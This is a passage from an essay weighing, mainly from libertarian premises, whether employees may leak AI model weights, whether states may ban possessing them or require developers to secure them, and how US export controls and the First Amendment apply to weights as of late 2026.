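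If an engineer argues that the public's gain from a better model justifies breaking her secrecy agreement, she has to count that gain over the same period as the risks. She could argue that her leak adds little danger because open models are only a few months behind. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months. But if an equally good open model will appear in nine months, most of the benefits of her leak will last only nine months too.

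An engineer who leaked model weights would be deciding for everyone. Suppose 100 employees can copy the weights, a leak would do more harm than good, and each employee has an independent 1% chance of misjudging this and leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the group. An engineer who finds that her colleagues have seen the same evidence and not leaked the weights should take that as a reason to doubt her judgement.

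Nozick's theory gives a leaker even less justification, because he thought people may not violate someone's rights just to produce a better overall result. He left open whether they may do so to prevent a catastrophe, which an engineer might face if she learns that her company plans to use its model to seize control of a government. Even then, as with other leaks that expose wrongdoing, revealing the plan would usually be better than giving everyone the same dangerous model.

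The case for using weights that have already leaked is much stronger than the case for leaking them. A researcher who downloads them to look for hidden flaws breaks no promise, and she adds little risk if she keeps her copy secure. Her work may help people defend themselves against others who have the weights. It may also slightly encourage future leaks by showing that they are useful. But the benefits of openness can justify her research without justifying the leak, just as a surgeon may learn from war injuries even if the war was wrong.

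### Banning possession and requiring security

Libertarians who accept a state generally want it to do little more than protect people's rights. If spreading certain weights violates the public's rights, such a state may forbid it. It is less clear whether the state may also forbid possessing the weights, because someone who only stores them hasn't yet exposed anybody to much danger.

Rothbard condemned nuclear weapons because nobody could use them against an aggressor without also killing innocent people. Most uses of a model with dangerous abilities, by contrast, are harmless. To enforce a ban on possession, the police would also have to search private computers, including those of many people who had done nothing risky. A libertarian could therefore accept such a ban only for a model so dangerous that even a careful owner imposed a serious risk on others, for example because thieves would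 probably copy it.

MacCarthy is more willing to ban open models, and wants the government to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He compares people who call this futile to opponents of gun control who say that only outlaws would have guns. He argues that attackers would need to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and that the law can regulate both. The gun comparison helps against the claim that a law is useless unless everyone obeys it. But weights are harder to eliminate than guns, because one surviving file can be copied for everyone, and LLaMA spread by torrent without any platform's cooperation. MacCarthy's argument about cloud companies is stronger, since the largest models need more chips than most people own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise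 thinks that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Nozick would make any ban conditional on compensation. He discussed a driver with epilepsy who might never have a seizure at the wheel. Other people may forbid him to drive for their own safety, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. On the same principle, a government that made a clinic delete a model it used for patients' records would owe the clinic something like the cost of switching to a safe one. It would owe nothing to a person whose only use for the model was planning attacks.

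Requiring developers to secure dangerous weights is easier to defend. Someone who keeps a tiger has to build a strong cage, even though they own the tiger and have no contract with the neighbours. A developer that guards dangerous weights carelessly likewise exposes people to a risk they didn't accept. The developer is responsible even though a thief would have to act first, because it knows that thieves are trying. It owes this duty to the public, so an employee or a customer can't waive it, and the developer's willingness to bear its own losses is no excuse. California's SB 53, which Graylin and Rosenwasser list as in force since January 2026, goes part of the way toward such a requirement by making large developers publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights.

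### US rules on exporting weights

As of early December 2026, the US export control list has no entry specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created one, numbered 4E091, in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 a new regulation rescinded most of it and removed 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The new regulation concentrates on chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

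Sending secret weights abroad can still be an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the Commerce Department has long treated offering software for download outside the United States as an export, but has not treated foreigners' use of software that stays on an American server as one. A developer may therefore need a licence to send weights to certain recipients, such as a military intelligence agency in China or Russia. The department can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs one.

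The department used such a letter against Anthropic in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the letter's lawfulness, because a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model. According to the essay, giving a foreigner the weights themselves would probably count as releasing the technology. It also notes an exception for software that is already widely available. A developer that publishes its weights to the whole world may therefore face fewer export rules than one that sends them privately to a single foreign customer. It is less clear whether the exception covers a file that somebody else published without the developer's consent.

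Export controls fit the argument from risk badly, because that argument depends on how likely a recipient is to hurt people, and nationality is a poor guide to this. The June order covered foreigners everywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that as many as 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs were born abroad, though some will have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. A rule against sending weights to a hostile army is much easier to justify.

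A libertarian also has reason to care how a government makes such decisions. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) complains that nobody could have foreseen the order, that the public learned of it from Anthropic, and that other companies offered models with similar abilities and received no letter. Although these objections don't show that the models were safe, they show why someone who accepts that governments may restrict dangerous weights might still refuse to let an official do it by private letter.

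The government's newer system for reviewing models has similar faults. It is officially voluntary, and in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration hadn't published the framework or made clear which models it covers. According to MacCarthy, it apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, it exempts the releases that nobody can reverse. The administration has considered harsher measures against Chinese open models, and Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

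Any American ban on publishing weights would probably also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program, and sued when it refused. A district court held that his source code was speech, as another Lawfare article recounts. People don't write or read weights as they do source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends designing any licensing system with protections for speech. That would suit a libertarian who accepts the argument from risk, because a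 government that had to show a judge its evidence would find it harder to call a model dangerous merely because it disliked the developer.
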